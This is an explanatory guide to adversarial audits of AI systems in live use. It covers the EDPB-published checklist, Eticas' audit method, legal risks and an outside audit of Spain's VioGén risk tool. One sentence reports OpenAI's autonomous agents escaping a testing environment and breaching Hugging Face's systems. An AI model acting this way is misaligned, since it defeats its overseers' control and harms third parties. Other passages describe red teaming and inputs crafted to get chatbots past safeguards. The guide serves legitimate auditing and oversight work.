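# Adversarial audits of AI systems in real use: what they involve and when an optional one is worth commissioning

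## What an adversarial audit is and why it is optional

An adversarial audit is an independent test of an AI system in live use. The auditor examines how the system behaves and what happened to the people exposed to it, rather than relying on what its operator says. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as a city that screens benefit claims or a company that offers a chatbot, and it may or may not have built the system. Much auditing does rely on the operator's account. In a documentation review, for example, the auditor judges a system from the operator's records, test reports and policies, and from interviews with staff.

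Gemma Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* is one published procedure that ends with such a test. She submitted it in January 2023 to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Board published it on 27 June 2024, according to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board published the results of the AI Auditing project*. The checklist is not Board policy, so the word "optional" has no legal force. The EDPB's *AI Auditing* project page states that external contractors prepared the material and that the views are the authors' own. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran mistakenly attributes the optional step to the Board in *European Data Protection Board publishes checklist on AI auditing and GDPR*. Galdon Clavell judged the step optional, and she has a professional interest in such audits. She works at the auditing firm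 Eticas, and a later Eticas publication names her as lead author of its guide to adversarial audits.

### The steps of the checklist

Galdon Clavell wrote the checklist mainly for machine learning systems, whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. The auditor and the development team work through the checklist together.

An audit begins with a model card, a document that describes the system's purpose, training data, variables, impact on different groups and the ways an affected person can contest a result. The operator and its suppliers provide this information. The auditor notes which supporting documents exist, such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement, and records a justification for any that are missing.

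The next step is a system map, which shows how the model fits into the wider technology and the decision process that uses its output. The auditor can draft the map from the model card, but the development team completes and validates it. At this stage an inspector from a data protection authority would also work through a long list of questions about version histories, responsibilities and purposes. Most of these questions are about whether the operator has documented something.

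In the third step, an inspector follows the data from the world into the model and back out, looking for points where bias can enter. For example, a sample may not match the population, or staff may defer too readily to the system. The evidence is again mostly the operator's paperwork, such as data quality procedures, validation results and logs of past errors. The inspector might check whether the operator's test plan included tests of the system's outputs, but does not yet run such a test.

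Calculation begins in the fourth step, bias testing. The auditor defines the groups at risk of discrimination, compares outputs with a benchmark, examines the training data and applies fairness metrics. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with two metrics. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that receive some outcome, the risk difference is p₁ − p₂ and the risk ratio is p₁/p₂. A system that shortlists 30% of women and 50% of men has a risk difference of −20 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.6. The auditor sometimes contacts affected people as well, but the data still come largely from the operator. If the operator provides an unrepresentative extract, the results will be wrong even if the calculations are correct.

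The adversarial audit is the optional last step, and the only one in which the auditor gathers the main evidence independently. This evidence is impact data, meaning records of how the system affected people. The auditor collects it from public web pages, from users, or with sock puppets, which are invented user profiles used to test how the system treats people with chosen traits.

Galdon Clavell does not explain why the adversarial audit is optional. Part of the reason is probably that it needs a running system, so an auditor cannot do it before launch. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) also acknowledges that such audits do not aim to be comprehensive or conclusive, because the auditor sees so little of the system's internal data. Iliyana Nalbantova, who researches adversarial audits at the firm, told Computer Weekly that they fill a gap where developers are unwilling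 to conduct internal audits, which Eticas usually favours.

### Four reasons for doing it anyway

The first reason is that omitted variables and proxies may become visible only once a system is in production. An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. A proxy is a recorded attribute that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders) gives an invented example. A recruiter judges candidates partly by their clothes, gives good clothes more weight for women, and never writes this down. A developer trains a model on the recruiter's past decisions. The model has no data on clothes, so it uses whatever in the records correlates with gender, and the result is biased.

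Galdon Clavell and her co-authors argue that an auditor could find signs of this fault in the training data, such as attributes that predict gender and different success rates for men and women, even though no model card would list clothing as a variable. A cooperative audit can therefore find traces of some omitted variables. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that more can change after launch: the incoming data can shift, users adjust their behaviour to a system's outputs, and they find uses for it that nobody planned.

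Galdon Clavell's second reason is that an auditor can trace the attributes of some models, particularly unsupervised ones, only by reverse engineering, which means working out from inputs and outputs what drives the results.

Her third point is that some harms are visible only across many cases. A single rejected applicant cannot tell whether a system treats her group worse than others, but a few thousand outcomes may be enough to show whether it does. Galdon Clavell connects this to what she calls learning bias, in which an unsupervised system adopts new variables and labels without human control.

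Finally, an adversarial audit can check whether the information the operator gave during the earlier steps is complete and accurate. More documents from the same operator cannot settle that question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about the companies that build the most capable models, because outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Of the four reasons, this one applies most widely, since every earlier step depends to some degree on the operator's material, whatever kind of model is being audited.

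### The rule about "unsupervised" systems

For these reasons, Galdon Clavell calls an adversarial audit "highly recommended" for "high-risk and unsupervised ML systems" (machine learning systems) once they are in use. She adds that it can also be done without the earlier steps when regulators or affected communities have no access to the system. This second point is easy to accept, because the earlier steps require access.

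The rule is harder to apply because it does not make clear whether a system must be both high-risk and unsupervised or just one of the two. Galdon Clavell also does not define "high-risk" here. Her model card refers to risk levels under the EU's AI Act, but the Act entered into force in August 2024, well over a year after she submitted the checklist.

"Unsupervised" has a settled technical meaning, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set it out. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that people have labeled, as when a spam filter learns from emails marked as spam or not spam. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the algorithm looks for structure in them, for instance by grouping similar chemical compounds. The Commission treats self-supervised learning, in which a system creates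 its own labels from the data, as a kind of unsupervised learning. Its examples of self-supervised learning include language models that learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Whether a system keeps learning after launch is separate from how its developer built it. The Commission uses the term "adaptiveness" to mean that a system's behaviour can change during use, so that the same input can later give a different result. For example, a developer can train a grouping model without labels and then run it unchanged for years, or retrain a supervised spam filter every night.

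The last step in Galdon Clavell's account of learning bias is loosely worded, but it does not prove that she confuses unsupervised learning with continuous learning. She describes a system that takes up new variables "without human intervention or control", which sounds like one that is still learning while in use. But she also writes that these variables emerge from the training data, which fits a model that formed its own categories before launch. Elsewhere in the checklist, she asks whether the model is supervised or unsupervised and, several pages later, whether the design is static, dynamic or one of continuous learning.

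Even so, the rule sorts systems badly. The recruiter's model in her own example is supervised, since it learned from labelled decisions, yet it has both an omitted variable and a proxy. A large supervised neural network can be just as hard to trace from its documents as an unsupervised one. Under the Commission's classification, at least the first stage of training is unsupervised for every large language model, including one that only corrects grammar. Adaptiveness would be a better criterion, because a test report on a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date. An auditor can reasonably apply the recommendation to high-risk systems regardless of training method, and ask separately whether each system changes in use.

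### Two meanings of "adversarial"

So far, "adversarial" has described the auditor's position towards the operator. In *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024) define adversarial audits as independent audits that the algorithm's creators did not commission, and relate them to older field experiments on discrimination. In one US experiment in the early 1970s, pairs of white or ethnic minority observers posed as couples and told the same story at 25 apartment houses with advertised vacancies. Fewer than half of the minority couples were told that an apartment was available, compared with 80% of the white couples. The observers acted as ordinary customers, hiding only the fact that they were testing, and did nothing to provoke discrimination.

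Galdon Clavell uses the term somewhat more broadly than this definition, because her optional step can come at the end of an audit that the operator itself arranged. An operator may pay for an adversarial audit, as long as the evidence does not come from the operator's own account of the system.

In computer security, "adversarial" describes inputs that somebody has designed to make a system fail, such as a request worded to get a chatbot past its safeguards. Vadlamani and colleagues use the word this way when they describe safety and security audits. Testing with ordinary inputs shows how a system treats people in normal use, while testing with adversarial ones shows what a determined person can get out of it, but little about how often anyone else would meet the same fault.

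Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, is adversarial in this second sense. Developers often agree to it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order, which describes such testing as "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a similar definition and notes a concern that the practice is sometimes done more for show than to reduce risk. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) classes red teaming as a form of AI auditing and describes how its scope has expanded from security flaws to biased and misleading behaviour. Red teamers and adversarial auditors may therefore look for the same fault by different means. Somebody who attacks a public chatbot without asking its operator is adversarial in both senses.

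Other audits take place at the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to have deep access to confidential information so they can verify developers' safety claims. They call this "third-party auditing", but Eticas uses "third-party" for audits done without the developer's cooperation. Invited auditors may still rely heavily on the company's account. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

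A company that invites outside investigators can tightly restrict their work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

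### What auditors can see

Auditors also differ in how much of the system they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access lies in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A documentation review relies on this last kind, which an auditor can have without any access to the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels that combine model access with information, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with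 comprehensive information.

| Kind of test | Operator cooperates | Hostile inputs | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation review | Yes | No | Documents and staff |
| Red teaming by invitation | Yes | Yes | Often black-box |
| Audit by invitation | Yes | Sometimes | Grey-box, on agreed terms |
| Outside audit with ordinary inputs | Not needed | No | Black-box |
| Outside attack on a public system | No | Yes | Black-box |

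Regulators fit in more than one row. Vadlamani and colleagues say they have grey-box or white-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator called in after an incident. The difference probably depends on the regulator's legal powers. *Algorithmic audit*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, notes that many regulators can already audit algorithms in their investigations. In *AI Forensics*, the typical grey-box case is a company that deploys another firm's model. The company has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data, so even if it is honest, it may be unable to vouch for the model.

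An auditor's independence is separate from its access to the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes journalists and civil society groups who test a system without direct access from outside teams who have access but no safeguards against conflicts of interest. The first group may be easier to trust even if it sees less of the system.

Black-box access has limits. Casper and colleagues observe that a system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. An outsider also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. Goyal and colleagues found that how much this matters depends on the question. They experimented on small artificial classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, and trained a second program, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. When the probe estimated the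 gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, access to the classifier's internals reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes.

In a second experiment, a simulated developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to one input as its answer to another. A probe that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at telling false answers from honest ones, however many queries it made. It improved only when it could see raw scores and internal layers. These were toy models, and a better method might detect more. Still, the result qualifies Galdon Clavell's fourth reason. Black-box access is well suited to checking an operator's claims about how a system treats different groups, but only if the answers are genuine. An auditor who has to request answers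 through the operator must trust it to pass on the real ones, which is a good reason to collect them as an ordinary user would.

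## How an adversarial audit is carried out

The auditor collects a system's answers as an ordinary user would, which takes a good deal of preparation. Eticas divides the work into nine steps, six of which come before the auditor gathers any data. The order is not strict, and some audits can skip a step.

### The nine steps

The auditor first chooses a system. Ideas can come from earlier research, press reports or people who believe a system has treated them unfairly. Eticas suggests weighing how much harm the system could do, then checking whether the auditor can use any part of it, find public information about it, reach the people it affects, or observe what goes in or comes out. Any one of these is enough to continue. If none is possible, the auditor should pause and ask public authorities for information, or look for an organisation that knows the people affected.

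The second step is to study the context by reading earlier work and interviewing experts, and to form hypotheses about who might be harmed and how. When Eticas prepared an audit of facial recognition in insurance, it found that earlier tests had covered women and people of colour but not people with disabilities that affect the face, so it decided to test the technology on people with Down syndrome.

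The auditor then identifies who built the system, who runs it, who promotes it and whom it affects. This produces a list of groups at risk, which later determines the groups the auditor compares.

The fourth step, a feasibility assessment, is the main point at which an auditor should decide whether to stop. The auditor lists possible data sources and judges whether they can be used lawfully. If there is no lawful way to get the data, Eticas considers the audit unfeasible for the time being.

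The insurance audit nearly ended at this stage. It examined Azul, a virtual assistant from the insurer Zurich Seguros that estimates a person's age, body mass index and smoking status from their face and uses the results in a life insurance quote. Azul needs a live person in front of the camera, and the company discloses nothing about its models, which ruled out four of the seven methods described below. Eticas first ran a pilot on public photographs, in which facial recognition software did significantly worse on people with Down syndrome than on others. Eticas used this finding to seek help from disability organisations. The pilot justified a test of Azul, which was still needed to find out how Azul itself performed.

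The fifth step is to find partners and agree in writing on who does what. Eticas recommends paying civil society groups for their time where possible. Partners can provide access and trust, but some have an interest in the result. For its audit of the ride-hailing apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain, Eticas worked with Taxi Project, which campaigns for taxi workers, the apps' competitors. A partner's interest does not make the data wrong, but it is a good reason to disclose the connection and keep the partner out of the analysis.

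In the sixth step, the auditor sets the scope, methods and timetable, and chooses a few questions that data can answer. In its audit of TikTok, Eticas asked whether recommended videos varied with the user's attitude to migration, the political leaning of the user's city and the date. It created nine accounts with different locations and attitudes to migration, and monitored them from 8 October to 1 December 2022, before and after the US midterm elections.

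Eticas usually contacts the operator before an audit to explain what it suspects. Eticas's head of marketing said in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing* that it gets no reply most of the time. Early contact gives the operator a chance to correct a misunderstanding, but also reveals that a test is coming. Since some operators manipulate the answers that auditors receive, it is often safer to collect the data first and ask for comment before publication.

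In the seventh step, data collection, the auditor should also record the data's limits, including the places, dates and groups covered. Participants sign a consent form that explains the risks and how the auditor will store and anonymise their information. Eticas doesn't say when to stop at this step, but an auditor should stop if the test begins to harm real people, for instance if fake applications use up the limited places in a scheme.

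The eighth step is analysis. Eticas suggests that an auditor who finds no bias should ask how to refine the method. This is sensible if the method was weak, but risky as a habit, because an auditor who keeps adjusting a test will eventually find a difference by chance. Even if the system treats everyone alike, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor should write down the planned comparisons before collecting data and report all of them.

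The audit ends by recommending changes for the operator to make and questions for regulators to pursue. Eticas advises publishing these recommendations in a report that also describes the method and its limitations, so that others can repeat the test.

### Seven ways to collect evidence

The guide's seven methods differ in how closely they match real use and in how much the auditor controls the system's inputs. Without that control, it is hard to show what caused a result.

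In an open-source code audit, the auditor reads the source code and, if possible, the training data. This can show what the developers intended and, for a machine learning system, what goal they trained it on. It cannot show what happens when the system is used with real people, so it is the furthest of the seven from real use. It is seldom possible because most operators keep their code secret. Even with the code, the work is slow, because individual engineers in large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform operates, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021).

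Scraping means sending a website many queries, by hand or with a program, and saving the results. It captures real output, but often as shown to visitors who are not logged in, so it can miss personalisation. It can show a pattern but not the reason for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a study of TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites for hiring freelancers, that looked for links between workers' race or gender and their position in search results. The researchers could not obtain the workers' locations. A site may reasonably favour workers who live nearby, and in a segregated city that alone could produce a racial difference.

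One of Eticas' own findings has a similar weakness. Eticas scraped fares on selected routes and found that Uber's prices tended to move with those of Cabify and Bolt, which it took as a sign of possible collusion. But heavy rain or a busy Friday evening could raise all three companies' prices without any coordination. Cabify denied the charge and told Computer Weekly that it sets its prices independently.

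Some platforms also offer an API, which lets a program request data directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats using an API as a separate method. It is easier than scraping, but the auditor has to check that the API gives the same results as the product people use.

An auditor who uses sock puppets, or invented profiles, controls the input. If two sets of profiles differ in only one trait and consistently get different results, that trait is the likely cause. Sock puppets are therefore better than scraping for testing discrimination, but they are less realistic than real users and cannot show how many people get each result.

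Crowdsourcing comes closest to everyday use. Volunteers donate their data or install software that records what a platform shows them. For its Citizen Browser project, the news organisation The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a browser that recorded what they saw on Facebook and YouTube. As The Markup itself warned, such data can show that two groups see different content, but not that the platform targeted them, since their friends and habits also differ. Such tools also tend to miss people who use only their phones, and recruiting a representative panel is expensive.

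In an experimental user audit, real people carry out tasks that the auditor has planned. The method suits systems that a program cannot easily fool, such as facial recognition. Eticas planned to test Azul with 20 people who have Down syndrome and 20 who do not, matched on characteristics such as age. Matching rules out some alternative explanations but not all, because an auditor cannot assign a disability at random. Such tests also tend to be small because participants have to be recruited.

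A comparative output audit compares a system's predictions with what later happened, with another system's output, or with a benchmark. Eticas used this method for part of its audit of VioGén, the tool that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Because the predictions come from real cases, the audit closely reflects real use. It can show how often a system is wrong and for whom, but it needs records of outcomes, which few operators publish. It also does not measure the harm the errors caused.

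The last method is the ethnographic audit, which relies on interviews, surveys and observation. Drivers told Eticas, for example, that ride-hailing apps could penalise them for absences that the law protects. Interviews can reveal harms that the system's outputs would not show, as well as how staff use a score in practice. Interviewees describe real experience, but they remember selectively and often cannot tell whether an algorithm or a manager made a decision, so their accounts are useful for forming hypotheses but poor for measuring bias.

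Eticas recommends combining a method that observes the system with one that examines its effects on people. For a first audit of a system that makes decisions about individuals, an auditor could reasonably start with a few interviews to find out what may be going wrong, then run a controlled test to measure it.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an online lender treats men and women differently. The auditor writes 500 loan applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The lender approves 300 of the men's applications (60%) and 260 of the women's (52%).

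The risk difference is 60% − 52% = 8 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 60/52, or about 1.15, so the men were about 15% more likely to get a loan.

Some of this difference could be luck. The standard error estimates how much the difference would typically vary if the auditor repeated the test with new applications. For two independent groups, it is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for each group, where p is the approval rate and n the number of applications:

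√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from about 2 to 14 points. If the auditor repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. It is also wide, so the result is compatible with a small difference or a very large one.

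An audit with fewer applications can detect only larger differences. With the same approval rates but only 100 applications per group, the interval would run from about −6 to 22 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. With 20 per group, as in the Azul test, a difference in a yes-or-no outcome would have to exceed roughly 30 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The formula treats the two groups as independent, but these applications come in matched pairs, so analyzing the pairs would usually give a somewhat narrower interval. The auditor also has to write 500 different applications. Sending ten applications 50 times each would show little beyond how the lender treats those ten cases.

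If the auditor sent the applications in random order and nothing else differed between the sets, the result is good evidence that the name caused the difference. It does not show which part of the process responded to the name. It could have been the model, a fraud filter, or an employee who overruled the model. The result also does not show that anyone intended to discriminate or that the lender broke the law. A name can suggest age or social class too, so it is best to use several names for each group.

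The 8 points also do not measure the gap between men and women among the lender's real customers, whose incomes and debts may differ from those in the invented applications. If the 1,000 applications had come from real customers, the gap would be calculated the same way, but the conclusion about its cause would be much weaker, because income or any other difference between the groups could explain the gap.

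### Where a test departs from real use

Unlike real users, invented ones usually have no purchases, friends or browsing history. Eticas notes that sock puppets also lack cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning visitor. A system that personalises its results may therefore have little information to base them on. The auditor also often cannot set a trait such as race directly, because the platform has no field for it or infers it from behaviour.

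One team that studied discrimination in online housing markets first trained its profiles, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Each profile visited websites popular with the group it was meant to represent. The researchers then checked whether it received different advertisements in a category typical of that group, because only profiles that passed such a check would be of much use in studying housing. This takes time and technical skill, but without it an auditor may conclude that a system treats groups equally when it has only failed to recognise which group each profile represents.

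A website may also detect that a program is making the queries and block it, or show it something no real user would see. The housing team had to avoid such detection. Slower queries and manual checks from ordinary devices help, and an auditor should compare some automated results with those of real people.

The device matters too. Most people use TikTok on a phone, but Eticas ran its nine automated accounts in a browser because the app was harder to study. The 1,620 videos it collected varied little with the accounts' attitudes or locations and included almost no political discussion of migration. People who use the app may see something different.

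Systems can also change while a test is running. If the lender updated its model after the auditor had sent all the men's applications but before the women's, the update could produce the whole 8-point difference. Sending men's and women's applications in mixed order avoids this problem, because any change then affects both groups.

Changes to a system between audits are harder to deal with. Earlier investigations by the *Wall Street Journal* and NewsGuard had found that TikTok picked up users' political interests within two hours. Eticas got different results and concluded that the company had probably adjusted its system since, though a difference in methods could also explain the contrast. Iliyana Nalbantova of Eticas told Computer Weekly that the firm has no fixed interval for repeating adversarial audits, but she suggested once or twice a year, and more often for social media. Small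 changes to a website's layout can also break a scraping tool, and The Markup had to update its browser constantly as Facebook changed its pages.

A system may show different content to two identical accounts. For part of its YouTube audit, Eticas compared one "migrant" account with one "non-migrant" account. With only one account of each kind, an auditor can't separate the effect of the profile from this ordinary variation. Running a few pairs of identical accounts would show how large the variation is.

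### Legal risks of testing without consent

Many websites' terms of service ban fake accounts or automated access. An auditor who breaks these terms may lose the account or face a civil lawsuit. The more serious worry, particularly in the United States, has been criminal prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it, and prosecutors could argue that anyone who breaks a website's terms has no authorisation.

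The leading case on audits is *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in March 2020. Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious jobseekers and vacancies on recruitment sites to test whether the sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They asked the court to rule that prosecuting them for this would violate their right to free speech.

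The court held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go largely unread, and that criminal penalties for breaking them would turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". A user commits the offence of unauthorised access only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password that restricts access to particular people. Wilson and Mislove intended to register their own accounts and pay any fees, so they would not bypass a gate. Since their plans were not criminal, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question.

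The ruling leaves considerable risk. Civil liability remains, and the court did not decide whether using another firm's business details to open an account would be a crime, or whether a letter telling a researcher to stop would withdraw permission. The decision also does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia (ZwillGen, 2020). The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* was about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search, and the justices left open whether contract terms can limit access. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore goes too far in citing the case as confirmation that breaking terms of service is not a crime under the Act.

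*Sandvig* is also of little help in tests of banks or public bodies. Wilson and Mislove promised to state in every invented profile that the person was not real, so that no employer would waste time on it. That could work if a simple algorithm ranks the candidates, but a system that reads the full text might react to the notice, and a caseworker would. Without the notice, an auditor who puts false information in a loan or benefit application could be accused of fraud. The auditor in the worked example would need legal advice before sending anything.

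Data protection law applies when an auditor uses information about real people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even collecting or reading such information counts as processing it. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of an auditor who takes CVs from the web to test a job recommendation system. The CVs are public, but the auditor may still need their owners' consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of revenue, and in France collecting personal data by unfair or unlawful means can also lead to five years in prison. Invented profiles avoid most of this problem, but crowdsourcing does not, because a volunteer's feed also contains other people's posts.

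Outside auditors cannot count on whistleblower protection. The EU's 2019 directive covers people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so it usually excludes researchers who have no working relationship with the operator. National laws may protect more people.

### Real data, crafted inputs and the courts

Data protection makes real data riskier to use, yet Le Merrer and colleagues argue that tests on real data hold up better in court. They distinguish two types of audit. In one, the "Bobby" audit, named after a policeman on patrol, the auditor checks existing data against a precise rule. For example, if a travel website states that it ranks flights by price, one search that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one disproves the statement, and a court can repeat the search by hand.

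In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor wants to know how the system works, for instance whether the website favours certain airlines, but has no precise rule to check. The auditor crafts many inputs and uses the answers to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. The conclusions are about the surrogate, so the operator can always argue that it is inaccurate. In 2022, Le Merrer and his co-authors knew of no court that had decided how much weight such evidence deserves. They expected auditors to use it mainly to alert the public.

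Evidence also has to be admissible. French courts may refuse evidence obtained unlawfully or unfairly, although a judge can accept it if it was necessary and the intrusion was proportionate. A Bobby audit is more exposed to this objection because it uses real data. Even if its evidence is stronger, a court may refuse it because of how the auditor obtained the inputs.

Whether the inputs are real and whether the auditor relies on a surrogate are separate questions, but the argument combines them. The loan test uses crafted applications but compares the lender's actual decisions, so the objection that a surrogate may be inaccurate does not apply. A court could still ask whether the applications were realistic and whether 8 points is enough to break the law. An auditor who expects a lawsuit should test a clearly defined rule, keep every input and output, and choose the least intrusive method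 that can answer the question. This advice is based on French civil procedure, and other countries have different rules.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or penalise researchers who test their models in good faith, even if the findings embarrass them. In return, researchers would protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

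More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 in support of protecting outside researchers who test AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Leading AI companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but few had done much about it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an assessment of seven leading developers, none of which offered these researchers comprehensive protection.

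US law does not clearly protect all AI research. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but testing a model for bias is not obviously security research. A lawyer at HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections. The US Copyright Office acknowledged a similar gap in that law but granted no exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

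HackerOne launched its own safe harbour in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, relax some terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The scheme is voluntary, is open to HackerOne's customers and covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had narrower arrangements at the time. OpenAI selected outside testers and commissioned their work, while Anthropic asked researchers to notify it before disclosing a flaw. An auditor therefore has to check each operator's terms, and the operators most reluctant to be audited are the least likely to offer protection.

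### When the operator commissions the audit

Permission from the operator removes much of the legal risk. Le Merrer and colleagues note that a contract can allow an auditor to do things that would otherwise break the terms. In the loan example, the lender could agree in advance to accept 1,000 invented applications, pay out no money and delete the records afterwards. It could also give the auditor its logs, which might show whether the model, a filter or an employee caused the difference.

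The operator can give permission only for itself. It cannot waive the data protection rights of real customers. If it uses another company's model, that company's terms may still forbid the test, so the auditor may need a second agreement with the supplier.

An auditor's independence is harder to secure when the operator pays. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the quality of the science. A contract for an adversarial audit should let the auditor choose the inputs and dates, collect the outputs directly and publish the results whatever they are. As few of the operator's staff as possible should know about the test, and those who handle applications should not know about it. If they can recognise the invented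 applications, the audit will measure how the lender behaves when it knows it is being tested.

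## Spain's domestic violence risk tool, audited from outside

VioGén is a computer system that Spanish police use to estimate how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In January 2022 it held about 674,000 cases, about 69,000 of them active, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas did the audit without the ministry's data and could not test the system directly.

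### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

When a woman reports violence, an officer questions her and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The indicators include death threats, extreme jealousy and the use of weapons. Each has a fixed weight, which the developers estimated from past cases. The system adds up the weights of those present and uses the total to assign the case one of five risk levels. The lowest level, "unappreciated", means the system detected no particular risk.

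| Risk level | Total score (earlier version of the form) | Active cases, 2015 | Active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | up to 9.4 | 68.05% | 45.30% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 26.11% | 41.82% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 5.63% | 12.02% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.19% | 0.83% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The risk level determines what the police do next. They reassess an extreme case within 72 hours but a low-risk case only every 60 days. Eticas counts only women at medium risk or above as receiving effective police protection. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. Since 2019, a second calculation, the H-scale, has estimated the risk of homicide and alerted judges and prosecutors to the most worrying cases.

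### An audit without the ministry's data

In 2018 Eticas published a first report on VioGén and offered the ministry a free internal audit. Eticas got a meeting only after a member of parliament stepped in, and the ministry never took up the offer or released the data the developers had used to build the system. In 2021 Eticas began a seven-month outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors of domestic violence.

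Eticas relied on a public record of homicides, interviews, and what the developers and other researchers had published, because most of the usual methods were impossible. There was no public website to scrape, and a sock puppet would have had to make a false complaint to the police, which is a crime.

Two of the audit's best-known findings come from published research. One is that officers leave the automatic score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded from this that VioGén is in practice an automated system. The figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, so it was eight years old at the time of the audit and predated the form then in use. If officers change only 5% of scores, they cannot correct many errors, but the figure does not prove that they defer to the system. They fill in the form themselves, so their judgement already affects the score, and they may often agree with it for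 good reason. A better test of whether they defer would be how often they raised the risk level for women who were later attacked.

Eticas also concluded that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the state can afford, and that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. In a 2017 thesis on the form, J. J. López-Ossorio explained that he wanted the boundaries between risk levels to leave few missed cases at the bottom and put most serious cases at medium or above, but also to produce a distribution that matched the resources available for protection. The thesis shows that resources influenced the boundaries, but not that the boundaries change with the budget, and the share of active cases at medium risk or above more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from 5.8% to 12.9%.

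### What the homicide records can show

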